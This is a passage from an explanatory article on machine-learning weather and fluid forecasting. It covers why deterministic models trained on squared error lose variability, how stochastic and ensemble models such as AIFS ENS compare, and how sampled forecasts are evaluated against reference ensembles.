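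The gain is clearest for tropical cyclones. Large-scale winds steer these storms, so the original GraphCast already predicted their tracks well. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, both the original and the retrained model put the storm within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original made it far too weak. In forecasts that started between June and September of that year, the original's storms weakened with lead time, while the retrained model's storms stayed about as strong as those in ECMWF's own analyses. The two models had equivalent position errors.

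The sharpened map is no longer the conditional mean. In the running example, the conditional mean ten steps ahead is 0.35 times the starting value. Making these forecasts vary as much as the outcomes requires multiplying them by 1/0.35, which gives back the starting value. From a start of 2, the sharpened forecast is 2, although the mean outcome is 0.70 and the true process is above 2 only 8% of the time. Sharpening raises the expected squared error, averaged over all starts, from 0.88 to 1.30.

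The sharpened map isn't a random draw from the possible futures either. The table compares four forecasts of a feature whose true value has variance 1. No forecast can have a correlation above 0.5 with that value.

| Forecast | Amplitude | Correlation with the truth | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 0 | – | 1.00 |
| Conditional mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sharpened | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
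| Random draw from the true distribution | 1 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The sharpened forecast has a smaller error than a random draw because it puts detail in the same places as the conditional mean, but at full strength. However, the same starting state always produces the same sharpened forecast, so the forecast shows no uncertainty about a feature that it has only partly predicted.

Subich and colleagues argue that sharpness and good ensembles are separate problems. Physical weather models are sharp in every run, and meteorologists make ensembles by perturbing the initial conditions. They also cite a large ensemble from 29 separately trained networks that was well calibrated although each member was too smooth.

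To test whether the restored detail was more than noise, they made a makeshift ensemble from nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart and were all valid at the same time. Retraining improved the ensemble's CRPS and barely changed the error of its mean. The extra variability therefore improved the forecast distribution, although the loss had no term that trained the model to produce one. The spread-to-error ratio is harder to interpret because the oldest and newest forecasts started four days apart and are not equally accurate.

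### Training over longer stretches of time

Brolly made the most direct comparison of the two approaches, using simulated two-layer quasi-geostrophic turbulence. This is a simplified model of the large eddies and jets in the atmosphere and ocean. A fine-grid simulation served as the truth. A coarse-grid version of the same equations takes less computation, but it leaves out the small eddies and so gets the large ones wrong.

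A neural network can correct a simulation at each step, and fluid dynamicists call this correction a closure. Brolly trained a deterministic and a stochastic closure on 100 simulated years and evaluated them on another 100. The networks were identical except that the stochastic one also received a field of random numbers at every step. The deterministic closure was trained to minimise the distance between its simulated flow and the true one, while the stochastic closure was trained to minimise the energy score, which adjusts that distance so that forecasts with the right amount of spread score best.

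He also varied the training window, which is how long the corrected model runs freely from a true state before the loss compares it with the truth. The windows ranged from a single two-hour step to many weeks.

Training over long windows exposes the network to its own errors, which ought to help, but it also exposes a deterministic model to outcomes that nobody could predict. Squared error penalises a model's own variance at every lead time, and at long lead times the true conditional mean settles at the long-run mean. The forecast with the lowest error is then the long-run mean with no spread. Brolly proves that every loss that measures the distance between one forecast and one outcome has a similar problem. With absolute distance, which his deterministic closure used, the best forecast is a kind of median instead of the mean, and the spread still vanishes.

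One set of parameters governs every step of the run, so this pressure alters the model's behaviour at short lead times as well. For example, imagine ripples on a lake, drifting on a current that the model can't detect. In each step they drift by an angle that stays the same throughout the run but varies from one run to another, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. After k steps, the average over all possible currents is the original ripple multiplied by exp(−0.005k²):

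| Steps ahead | Amplitude of the conditional mean | Damping per step that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.951 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.905 |

A deterministic model that multiplies the ripples by the same factor at every step has to use a compromise value. If it is trained on single steps, it uses 0.995, and the ripples take about 139 steps to lose half their height. If it is trained on the tenth step, it uses 0.951, and they take 14. The longer the training window, the faster the model damps the ripples it is supposed to simulate.

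A stochastic model can instead keep every ripple at full height and shift it by a random angle at each step, so the ensemble average fades while each member stays realistic. A strictly proper score does not penalize spread in itself. Brolly shows that at long lead times the expected score becomes a constant plus the divergence between the model's long-run distribution and the true one. The proof assumes that the true system's state becomes independent of its starting state over time and that the model's forecasts converge. Under those conditions, the best possible model at long lead times has the correct climatology.

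The ripples also explain why randomness alone was not enough in Brolly's experiment. A model trained on single steps draws a new shift at each step, like the forecaster who guessed a new wind for the balloon every hour. After ten steps, its forecasts have only about a third of the right spread. Training on longer windows lets the model learn larger shifts, which partly make up for its lack of memory.

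Deterministic closures trained on windows shorter than four days became unstable before the end of a 100-year run, as did stochastic closures trained on windows shorter than two days. The deterministic closure's long-run statistics were best with a window of about 24 days and got worse with longer ones, as the flow became too smooth. The stochastic closure improved as the window grew and then levelled off.

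Brolly measured how well each model reproduced the flow's energy spectrum by averaging the squared logarithm of the ratio between the simulated and true energy at each scale. The table gives the result for the best window of each kind. The last column converts it to the typical factor by which the simulated and true energy differ, assuming the logarithms are natural.

| Coarse model | Spectrum error | Typical factor by which the energy is wrong |
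|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.229 | 1.6 |
| Deterministic correction | 0.056 | 1.27 |
| Stochastic correction | 0.0037 | 1.06 |

The deterministic correction was a real improvement over no correction, but its flow still lacked energy at scales below about 25 km. With the stochastic correction, the flow had the right energy nearly everywhere, and the ensembles had better energy scores at every lead time from 1 to 30 days.

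Because the networks were so closely matched, size and architecture can't explain the difference in results. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the random inputs from that of the new loss, but the two changes only make sense together. A network without random inputs has no spread for the energy score to reward, and a network trained with a distance loss would learn to ignore random inputs. The evidence comes from one idealised fluid and from a network that corrects a physical solver, which may be easier than replacing the solver altogether.

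### When a deterministic model keeps its variability

Variability collapses when a deterministic model is trained to match outcomes that its input doesn't determine. Deterministic models can otherwise produce variability. A computer's random-number generator follows a deterministic rule, yet its output has the long-run statistics of dice, and the physical models that forecasters have used since the 1950s produce realistic storms without any random input. If the input does determine the outcome, the conditional variance is zero and the conditional mean is the outcome itself. A network trained with squared error then learns the true rule, and the chaos in that rule generates the variability.

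Louw and Ortega (2025), in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems*, prove a version of this for deterministic systems. They consider models that carry an internal memory from step to step, as recurrent neural networks do. They show that if such a model matches the values and slopes of the true rule closely enough, a cloud of starting points that moves under the model stays close to the true cloud forever, even though the individual trajectories soon diverge. The true system must also keep its qualitative behaviour under small changes to the rule and eventually spread any reasonable cloud of points into the same long-run distribution.

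They tested the idea on the Lorenz system of 1963, three equations whose trajectories loop around two lobes and switch between them unpredictably. They trained a network with 1,000 internal variables on noise-free data on the full state to predict steps of 0.02 time units, and started 1,000 predicted trajectories on the right-hand lobe. Small errors in this system grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 1.1 time units. After 18 such intervals, each predicted trajectory was as far from the true one as an unrelated trajectory would be. But together the predicted trajectories had spread over both lobes in the right proportions, and the difference between the predicted and true distributions stayed small for the rest of the run.

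The Lorenz system doesn't meet the theorem's stability condition, so the result held in a case the proof doesn't cover. In some runs, however, the network had false resting points or cycles away from the true attractor, and trajectories that started in the wrong place ended up there. Other researchers have also found networks with excellent one-step forecasts whose long runs bear no relation to the system. Louw and Ortega suggest that such networks may match the values of the true rule but not its slopes. They leave stochastic systems as an open question.

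Another approach changes what the deterministic model is trained to match. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (Huang, Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang, 2026) divides the possible states into cells, and one of its losses compares how much time the model and the data spend in each cell. In a test on the Lorenz system, networks had to learn one of the three equations from 500 noisy pairs of states. The model trained with this loss had a one-step RMSE of 0.41 on clean test data, against 0.74 for a model trained on one-step squared error. Its long-run distribution was also closer to the true one, at a distance of 9.6 against 12.3. On a larger system, its one-step RMSE was 0.04 against 0.09, but the distances, 2.5 and 3.0, were within each other's margin of variation over ten training runs.

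The noise in these tests was in the measurements, not in the dynamics, so the results concern learning a deterministic rule from noisy data. Training with squared error on noisy inputs blurs the learned rule, whereas statistics computed over many points average out the noise.

Matching the long-run distribution can't identify the dynamics by itself. In the running example, a process that multiplies by 0.5 and adds kicks of variance 0.75 has the same long-run distribution as the true one, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, but its correlation with its past decays much faster. Huang, Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang therefore let the network learn only part of the system with this loss. Their other loss compares the probabilities of moving between cells, which also captures the motion, and with it they could learn all the equations.

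Other researchers add a statistical penalty to an ordinary forecasting loss. *Conditional Quantum Priors for Chaotic Fluid Dynamics* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a penalty cut a deterministic model's squared error by 66% over 318 steps of a simulated turbulent flow. Squared error is a weak measure that far ahead, though, because a forecast that has lost its variation can also score well.

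The deterministic climate model that preceded ACE2.5-ERA5 can run for decades of simulated time without dying out. Google's NeuralGCM solves the physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest. Subich and colleagues identify it as one of the few global models that dealt with smoothing even in its deterministic form. Its training applied squared error only to smoothed maps and used a separate term to match the energy of the small scales, regardless of their position. They note that nobody knows whether the physics or the losses made the difference. In either case, the designers did not train the model to match unpredictable details point by point.

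The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they study systems with different amounts of randomness in each step. The Lorenz test had none, while in the running example it is 19% of the long-run variance. In the earlier test on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the Transformer did well when 0.2% of the variance was new at each step and badly when 86% was.

A shorter step reduces the hidden share, but this helps only if the hidden influence persists. The ripples drift steadily on their unseen current, so in a step one-tenth as long the unknown shift is one-tenth as large and the best damping factor is 0.99995. Ten such steps damp the ripples by 0.05%, compared with 0.5% for one long step. In the running example, the kicks are independent, so a model with steps one-tenth as long would multiply by 0.9 to the power 0.1 each time. Over ten steps that comes to 0.9 again, and the rollout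 would collapse just as fast.

Even a deterministic system can be effectively random over a long time step. Over 20 time units, errors in the Lorenz system grow by a factor of about 70 million. No network could learn to predict that far in a single step, so one trained to try with squared error would return something close to the long-run mean.

In a six-hour weather forecast, a model's inputs determine large-scale features better than small-scale ones, so a deterministic model can simulate broad pressure systems realistically but fail to reproduce showers. It may therefore be good enough for predicting global temperature but not the number of severe storms in a region.

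### Weather systems in late 2026

ECMWF runs both kinds of machine-learning model every day. When the AIFS ensemble became operational on 1 July 2025, ECMWF (2025) acknowledged the accuracy of its deterministic model, AIFS Single, but judged the full range of scenarios to be much more valuable to users. The ensemble also outperformed the physics-based ensemble on many measures, despite its coarser grid. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20%, including for surface temperature, and its next newsletter reported gains of up to 25%.

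The gains aren't uniform. The machine-learning ensemble, AIFS ENS, was worse than the physical ensemble at predicting temperature high in the atmosphere, at the 100-hectopascal level. When both were checked against weather station observations, AIFS ENS was better for temperature two metres above the ground at all lead times, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, but better for daily rainfall only in the first half of the forecast. In the first days, AIFS ENS sometimes looked worse than the physical ensemble when the reference was the physical system's own analysis, but not when it was direct measurements.

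Good scores don't guarantee that a model moves energy and errors between scales as the atmosphere does. Lorenz described how tiny differences spread from small scales to large ones. These differences grow fastest when they are weakest, at first mainly in thunderstorms. This butterfly effect makes the two-week limit on forecasts hard to extend.

In deterministic machine-learning models, forecasts from slightly different starting states don't separate at the expected speed. Researchers found this in Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora. The result fits with such models learning a conditional mean, which already averages over the unknown small scales, so a tiny change in the starting map barely changes it.

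Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested whether ensemble models do better. They compared four of them with ECMWF's physical ensemble, using 50 members each, for five days from 26 June 2021. They measured the energy of the 500-hectopascal wind at every scale and how much the members differed at each. The table describes the energy at wavelengths below roughly 400 km.

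| Ensemble | Source of the differences between members | Amount of energy | Change in energy over 4½ days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical model | Varied starting states and physics | Realistic | Falls |
| NeuralGCM | Random inputs with learned patterns | Too low | Falls, but not in the expected way |
| FourCastNet 3 | Random inputs with smooth patterns | Realistic | Stays near zero, with an artificial peak |
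| AIFS ENS | Independent random numbers at each point | Realistic | Rises |
| GenCast | Independent random numbers at each point | Realistic | Rises |

The three models without physical equations had about the right amount of small-scale energy, which deterministic models lack. NeuralGCM's energy was too low above wavenumber 70. Its distributional loss covered wave components only up to wavenumber 80, because the physical part of the model filters out shorter waves to keep the simulation stable.

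In the physical model, the short waves lose energy during the forecast, which the researchers interpret as a transfer to longer waves. Of the four machine-learning models, only NeuralGCM showed a similar loss. AIFS ENS and GenCast accumulated energy at short wavelengths, and the researchers suspect this happens because both models use random numbers that are unrelated from one point to the next. Part of the physical model's energy loss may come from damping the small-scale perturbations deliberately included in its starting states, which complicates the comparison.

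In all four models, the differences between ensemble members shifted to larger scales over time, as expected. The researchers conclude that the models do not reproduce the fast early growth of small-scale errors well, but their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At wavenumber 100, its members began with less than a tenth of the physical ensemble's spread, and the gap did not close. At the first forecast time, the members of AIFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 and GenCast already differed at that scale by about as much as they ever would, so there was no early growth left to observe. Testing the butterfly effect in those models would require a much smaller initial spread. All of the results come from one summer start date, which the researchers chose for its strong thunderstorm activity over North America.

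The same family of models now forecasts beyond the two-week limit, where only distributions are useful. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (4 December 2026) describes an experimental version of AIFS ENS that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It advances in 24-hour steps, so it reaches week 6 in about 40 steps, a quarter as many as with six-hour steps, and has fewer chances to accumulate errors. Each longer step skips more of the weather's evolution, so a deterministic model of the same kind would blur more per step. AIFS-SUBS keeps the probabilistic training of AIFS ENS.

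From week 2 to week 6, AIFS-SUBS matches the probabilistic skill of ECMWF's physical ensemble, with much smaller systematic errors. Much of the skill at this range comes from rare events, so ECMWF held back five years, 2007 to 2011, for testing. One such event is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that travels eastwards around the globe over several weeks. In a 30-day forecast from January 2010, the oscillation faded too quickly in the physical model but kept its strength in AIFS-SUBS. AIFS-SUBS forecasts the oscillation skilfully for about eight days longer than the physical model, as measured by the heat radiated to space above the storms.

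## How are samples checked against the true conditional mean and variance?

Researchers can run a simulator thousands of times from the same known state, with fresh randomness each time, and compare the resulting reference ensemble with samples from the forecaster. They can't do this with real weather because we observe only one future for each day.

### The comparison, one starting state at a time

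The basic test has five steps:

1. Pick a starting state, usually at random from a long simulation.
2. Run the simulator many times from that state to the chosen lead time.
3. Draw many samples from the forecaster for the same state and lead time.
4. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each ensemble, and square the differences between them.
5. Repeat for many starting states and average the squares.

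In the running example, the model that adds the correct kicks but multiplies by 0.95 instead of 0.9 is almost perfect one step ahead, but this test reveals its errors at longer lead times. Ten steps from a start of 2, the true futures have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The model's samples have a mean of 1.20, which is 0.50 too high, and a standard deviation of 1.12, which is 19% too large.

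The error in the model's mean is a quarter of the starting value. The mean is 0.50 too high from a start of 2, 0.50 too low from a start of −2, and exactly right from a start of 0. The errors from 2 and −2 would cancel if the researcher averaged them without squaring. The root-mean-square error is 0.25 over starts drawn from the long-run distribution.

### How much of the difference is noise

Two ensembles drawn from the same distribution have slightly different means and standard deviations. The average of N independent samples has variance σ²/N, so the mean is uncertain by σ/√N. For Gaussian samples, the estimated variance has a relative uncertainty of about √(2/N). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the standard deviation is uncertain by about σ/√(2N).

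| Samples | Uncertainty of the mean | Uncertainty of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% of σ | 7% of σ |
| 300 | 5.8% of σ | 4.1% of σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2% of σ | 2.2% of σ |
| 10,000 | 1% of σ | 0.7% of σ |

Huang and colleagues point out in their work on molecular simulation that a tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many samples. The standard deviation is harder to estimate when extreme values are common. For an exponential distribution, which is a rough model of rainfall amounts, 100 samples give the standard deviation to within about 14%.

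Both ensembles contribute sampling noise. With 100 samples on each side, the noise in the example above is about 0.15 for the difference in means and 0.10 for the difference in standard deviations. The error of 0.50 in the mean would be clear, but the error of 0.18 in the standard deviation could be due to sampling noise. With 10,000 samples on each side, the noise is ten times smaller and both errors would be clear.

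Noise inflates a squared error by a known amount, so it can be subtracted. Suppose the forecaster's distribution has mean m̂ and variance v̂, and the true one has mean m and variance v. If x̄ is the average of N samples and ȳ the average of M reference futures, then:

average of (x̄ − ȳ)² = (m̂ − m)² + v̂/N + v/M

Because the two ensembles are independent, the cross terms average to zero. Subtracting each ensemble's estimated variance, divided by its size, from the squared difference between the sample means therefore gives an unbiased estimate of (m̂ − m)². For a perfect forecaster of the running example at ten steps, with 100 samples on each side, the uncorrected squared difference averages 0.018, which would look like a typical error of 0.13. The corrected value averages zero but can be negative for a single state, so the averaging over states has to come before the square root. For standard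 deviations, the amount to subtract is about half as large if the samples are Gaussian.

Weather forecasters use only half of this correction. Subich and colleagues subtract the ensemble variance divided by the number of members at every grid point, because their nine-member ensembles would otherwise look worse than they are. *Improving Ensemble CAPE Forecasts with a Diffusion Model Incorporating Aerosol Information* (2026) does the same for forecasts of the energy available to thunderstorms. With a single outcome instead of a reference ensemble, M is 1, and the conditional variance v stays in the result because it can't be estimated separately.

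The same bias affects comparisons between models. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) uses five runs of each climate model, so the apparent disagreement between models includes a fifth of the variance among runs of the same model. Subtracting that variance reduced the disagreement but did not change the paper's conclusions.

### Five clusters and a randomly stirred fluid

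Chen and colleagues, whose interpolant builds a random path from the current state to the next, first tested it on a particle that moves among five clusters arranged in a ring. The particle wanders near one cluster until it jumps 72 degrees counterclockwise to the next. Jumps happen at random times, about twice per time unit. If the particle starts at the centre of a cluster, after half a time unit it has made no jump with probability 37%, one jump with probability 37% and two with probability 18%. The conditional mean is then only half as far from the centre of the ring as the clusters are, in a region the particle almost never visits.

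A network trained on 100,000 pairs of particle positions half a time unit apart reached longer lead times by applying its forecasts repeatedly. Plots of the generated and true densities agreed closely at several lead times, including ones long enough that the particle's position no longer depended on where it started. The evidence is visual, though in two dimensions a plot can reveal errors in a distribution fairly well.

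The second test was a two-dimensional fluid on a 128 by 128 grid, stirred by eight independent random forces. For each of 50 starting states, Chen and colleagues generated 300 futures with the simulator and 300 with their model. The fluid's correlation with its starting state falls to about 0.25 after one time unit and 0.1 after two, so futures from the same state vary widely. After two time units, or four model steps, the model's maps of the mean and standard deviation closely resembled the simulator's.

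The appendix compares this model with a network of the same design trained on squared error. The first two rows of the table are for a single step of half a time unit. The last row is for 100 steps and concerns total enstrophy, the sum of the squared swirl strength over the whole map.

| Relative error | Interpolant | Network trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 11% | 23% |
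| Conditional standard deviation | 6.8% | No spread to compare |
| Long-run average of total enstrophy | 0.6% | 30% |

Some of the interpolant's error is probably sampling noise. If both ensembles had 300 members and the values at each point were roughly Gaussian, the standard deviations of two perfect ensembles would differ by 5.8%. Subtracting that from the measured 6.8%, in squares, leaves about 3.6%. Estimating the noise in the mean requires knowing how large the spread is relative to the mean. If the spread equaled the mean, noise alone would produce an error of about 8%, compared with the measured 11%.

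The network trained on squared error had the larger error in the mean, and sampling noise can't be the cause because its single forecast adds none. Both methods should reach the same conditional mean with unlimited data, so the gap reflects how well these two networks trained and may not appear with other networks. Theory does predict the 30% error in long-run enstrophy, because a rollout of the mean leaves out the variance that each step should add.

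### Plausible samples from the wrong distribution

The randomness in Chen and colleagues' fluid comes from the forcing, so building a reference ensemble only requires drawing new random forces. Spitzer and colleagues built theirs by taking one coarse picture, filling in the missing fine detail in many different ways, and running the simulator on each version.

Each of their five systems has 80 starting states for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. Each training state has 200 futures. Each test state has 10,000 reference futures, so the sampling error of the mean is about 1% of the standard deviation. They have released the datasets, which they believe are the first designed for this kind of test.

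Two generative forecasters, a diffusion model and Chen and colleagues' interpolant, were trained to predict the final state directly from the starting state. For a swirling fluid without viscosity (Euler flow), the individual samples looked realistic, but the distributions were wrong. The true mean has a distinct large-scale pattern, and the true spread is much larger in some places than in others. In the forecasters' means this pattern was faint, and their spreads were nearly uniform, so the samples resembled real flows but had little to do with the particular starting state.

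An overall measure of spread would not have shown this. Spitzer and colleagues divided the average distance between two generated samples by the average distance between two true futures. This ratio should be 1. It was 1.06 for both direct forecasters and 0.93 for a version of the interpolant that reached the final time in ten shorter steps, even though that version recovered the pattern of the mean and the regions of high and low spread.

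The error in the mean did differ, at 5.2 for the direct interpolant and 1.9 for the ten-step version over the 196 numbers that describe the coarse picture. This test used only 200 samples on each side, so noise alone could produce a distance of up to about 1.4 if each number was scaled to a variance of 1. In that case, the true error is between 1.3 and 1.9 for the ten-step version and at least 5.0 for the direct interpolant.

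For their main score, Spitzer and colleagues pass every picture through an image-recognition network, which turns it into 2,023 numbers that record the patterns and where they are. They then compare the mean and covariance of these numbers between 10,000 generated and 10,000 true futures, using the Fréchet distance. For a single number with means m and m̂ and standard deviations s and ŝ, this distance is:

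(m − m̂)² + (s − ŝ)²

The usual version of this score for images averages over position, which loses information that matters in a forecast. When Spitzer and colleagues replaced true Euler flows with their mirror images, the usual score rose to 2.8 times its baseline, the value for two halves of the same reference ensemble. Their version of the score rose to 7.7 times its baseline.

The table gives the error of forecasts made in one jump and in several shorter steps, averaged over the ten test states.

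| System | Diffusion, one jump | Interpolant, one jump | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler flow | 56 | 57 | 54 | 23 | 16 | 18 | 23 |
| Surface flow of a rotating fluid | 119 | 138 | 83 | 44 | 51 | 89 | 87 |
| Waves in an uneven medium | 123 | 116 | 71 | 37 | 45 | 58 | 63 |
| Waves with a cubic restoring force | 92 | 98 | 100 | 53 | 23 | 16 | 18 |
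| Substance carried by a steady flow | 8 | 9 | 19 | 33 | 41 | 57 | 75 |

In four of the systems, the best forecasts took 5 to 20 steps and reduced the error by a factor of roughly three to six compared with a single-step forecast. For the passive scalar, a substance carried here by a steady flow, every extra step made the forecast worse.

Each entry comes from one training run and ten test states. The states differ a good deal, and the standard error for the rotating fluid's direct forecast is 23. But on Euler flow, the ten-step version beat both direct forecasters on all ten states.

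The reference ensembles also depend on how the researchers drew the fine detail. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the rotating-fluid test with fine detail whose strength depended on the coarse picture. The direct interpolant scored 142, and the stepwise version scored 53.

### Why a few steps can beat one

The comparison did not disadvantage the direct forecaster, which makes its prediction in a single jump. All versions trained on 16,000 pairs of states with the same number of updates. The direct forecaster got one pair from each of 16,000 simulated runs, while a ten-step forecaster got ten pairs from each of 1,600 runs. Direct forecasters still performed poorly with more sampling effort.

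By the end of training, the direct interpolant reproduced the reference distributions for its 80 Euler training states almost perfectly but did badly on new states. It had memorised those 80 distributions without learning how the forecast depends on the state. Training on 800 starting states with 20 futures each reduced its error from 60 to 49. With 16,000 starting states and one future each, which is closer to a real historical record, the error was 44, compared with 15 for ten steps.

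Short steps are easier to learn because the future depends on the present in a simpler way. Spitzer and colleagues show this with a point that rotates in a plane at a speed the forecaster knows. The point makes at most half a turn in either direction by the end of the forecast, and the forecaster can fit only a quadratic formula in the speed and position. The best such formula for the conditional mean over the whole forecast has an average squared error equal to 70% of the conditional mean's average square. If the same kind of formula is fitted to a tenth of the time and applied ten times, the error is about 2%, because the ten applications produce a polynomial of degree ten in the speed.

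Short steps lose memory because at each one the forecaster passes on only a coarse picture and in effect draws new fine detail to go with it. The forecaster in the balloon example did the same by guessing the wind afresh every hour. This cut the balloon's spread after ten hours from 10 km to 3.2 km, and a new guess every minute would cut it to 0.4 km.

Spitzer and colleagues prove a general result for smooth deterministic systems with hidden detail. As the steps shrink, a chain of exact transitions loses all its spread and follows the average velocity of the coarse state. Shorter steps therefore make a generative forecaster behave more like a point forecaster, even if every step is a perfect sample.

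Adding a hidden Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process that pushes the rotating point combines the two effects. If the hidden push supplies a small enough share of the final variance, the best number of steps is finite and greater than one. This number grows with the fourth power of the rotation speed and shrinks with the square of that share. If the point doesn't rotate, a single jump is exact and any chain of steps is worse.

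The passive scalar resembles this last case. Its forecast distribution is Gaussian, and only the mean changes with the starting picture, as a linear function plus a constant. A network can learn that in one jump, so extra steps have only drawbacks. Linearity alone doesn't make a single jump easy. The waves in an uneven medium are also linear, but their covariance depends on the starting picture.

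It is less clear how much of the rise in error at large numbers of steps comes from lost memory. In theory, giving the network the original picture again at every step removes the memory error. This cut the error at 40 steps from 75 to 50 on the passive scalar, so memory was part of the problem there, but it didn't help on Euler flow at any number of steps tested. Longer chains also train on fewer separate runs and accumulate more learning errors, and either could explain the rise. The theory doesn't predict the best number of steps for the five systems.

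Accuracy depends on what the forecaster passes on at each step, as well as how often it does so. For the waves, Spitzer and colleagues trained simple point forecasters that passed on only the wave's height. The correlation between their forecast and the true conditional mean fell from 0.73 for a single jump to 0.11 after five steps. Height alone doesn't show whether a wave is rising or falling. When the forecasters also passed on an estimate of how fast the height was changing, the correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.87.

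### Right over all starts, wrong from each one

Researchers often check a forecaster by pooling its samples over many starting states and comparing statistics such as the energy spectrum with the true ones. This check can miss errors in the conditional mean. In the running example, a forecaster could get the sign wrong and draw the next value from a Gaussian with mean −0.9x and variance 0.19. Pooled over starts from the long-run distribution, its samples have the correct mean of 0 and the correct variance of 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. But from a start of 2, it forecasts values near −1.8 when the true ones are near 1.8, more than eight standard deviations away.

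Another limitation of spatial spectra is that they measure how much variation there is at each scale but not where it is. Moving every storm on a map 500 km east leaves the spectrum unchanged.

Lost memory produces this kind of error. Spitzer and colleagues point out that a chain of exact transitions gives the correct pooled distribution at every step, even if the forecasts from individual starting points are wrong. If thousands of balloons start evenly spread around the equator, they stay evenly spread whether their winds last all day or change every minute. A researcher would see that the forecasts are too narrow only by following balloons from one launch site.

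Chen and colleagues pooled several of their checks in this way, including the spectra averaged over 50 starting states and the long-run enstrophy. These checks show that the fluid keeps its variability. The evidence that the forecasts are right comes from the maps of the mean and standard deviation for a fixed starting state.

Comparing pairs of starting and final states can miss large forecast errors, even though their joint distribution determines every conditional distribution. Suppose a forecaster always gives the correct forecast for a state very slightly different from the one it received. Its pairs would be nearly right, but its forecasts could still be badly wrong in a system where tiny differences grow quickly.

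Real weather has no reference ensembles, but grouping similar starting states gives a partial check. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) tests three deterministic weather models on the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the circulation around the Arctic, 6 to 10 days ahead. Averaged over all starting dates, GraphCast had the smallest error in the mean (0.010, against 0.032 for Pangu-Weather and 0.067 for FengWu). When the study grouped the dates by atmospheric patterns that tend to precede a shift in the index, GraphCast had the largest error in the conditional mean, because its errors on different kinds of days had cancelled in the overall average. The ranking varied by group, though, and GraphCast beat FengWu before strong negative shifts.

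### When the mean and variance both match

Suppose the true outcome is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the forecast is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The true distribution has the same mean and variance, so the forecast would pass the state-by-state test above, even with unlimited samples. But the forecast puts 38% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, where the outcome never falls.

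Researchers use several distances that are zero only if the two distributions are identical. The table gives their values for the coin and the Gaussian, along with the Fréchet distance, which compares only means and covariances.

| Distance | How it works | Coin against Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | Compares means and covariances | 0 |
| Largest cumulative gap | Finds the threshold where the probabilities of falling below it differ most | 0.34 |
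| 1-Wasserstein | Average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other | 0.54 |
| Energy distance | Compares distances between the two ensembles with distances inside each | 0.20 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Averages the logarithm of the ratio of true to forecast density | Infinite |

The energy distance for samples X from the forecast and Y from the truth is:

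2 × average of ‖X − Y‖ − average of ‖X − X′‖ − average of ‖Y − Y′‖

This is twice the difference between the forecast's expected energy score and the lowest possible expected score. The last term, the average distance between two true futures, can't be estimated from a single outcome, so it requires a reference ensemble.

Spitzer and colleagues used the energy distance to choose between versions of their models. They left out the distance from each sample to itself, as the fair CRPS does, so a perfect forecaster scores zero on average and sometimes slightly below zero. The Wasserstein distance has no such simple correction. A common way to find its noise level is to split the reference ensemble in half and measure the distance between the halves.

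In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance can be computed by sorting the samples. For whole maps, estimating it takes far too many samples, so researchers often project the maps onto many random directions and average the distances along each, giving a sliced Wasserstein distance. Over 100 directions, Spitzer and colleagues got 0.39 for both direct forecasters of Euler flow and 0.19 for the ten-step version. These results support the ranking from their Fréchet score, which would be the same for a coin flip and a Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

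Computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence requires densities, so in practice it is limited to one or two numbers at a time. Chen and colleagues used 6,000 samples to compute it for the total enstrophy and total energy of their fluid, one time unit after a single starting state.

| Sampler | Divergence for enstrophy | Divergence for energy |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolant, usual noise | 0.0085 | 0.0040 |
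| Interpolant, Föllmer noise | 0.0028 | 0.0072 |
| Flow matching from random noise | 0.0036 | 0.0217 |

All six values are small. Chen and colleagues conclude that the interpolant is more accurate than flow matching, and the results clearly support this for energy. For enstrophy, flow matching was more accurate than the interpolant with its usual noise, and the Föllmer version's advantage over flow matching was smaller than the uncertainty of either estimate. The comparison used only one starting state, which is weak evidence for a general ranking.

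Molinaro, Lanthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for fast and accurate statistical computation of fluids*, compared a diffusion model with reference ensembles of three-dimensional turbulence by mean, standard deviation and 1-Wasserstein distance. They trained on one outcome per starting state and tested on clusters of almost identical starting states, whose true futures spread apart because the flow is chaotic. On the Taylor–Green vortex, a standard test flow that breaks down into turbulence, the diffusion model was about ten times as accurate in standard deviation and Wasserstein distance as networks trained on squared error, whose ensembles collapsed almost to a single value at each point.

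Molinaro and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance at each point and summed the results over the whole flow. Like CRPS averaged over a weather map, this sum doesn't measure whether the relationships between points are right. They also compared vorticity, which depends on how velocity differs between neighbouring points, and found that the generated fields looked the same as the true ones.

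Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. At every lead time, the forecasts scored better than random draws from past years on CRPS but worse on the variogram score, which tests the differences between gauges. The model reproduced the relationships between gauges poorly, and its largest failure was between Atlantic City and the southern tip of Manhattan, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98.

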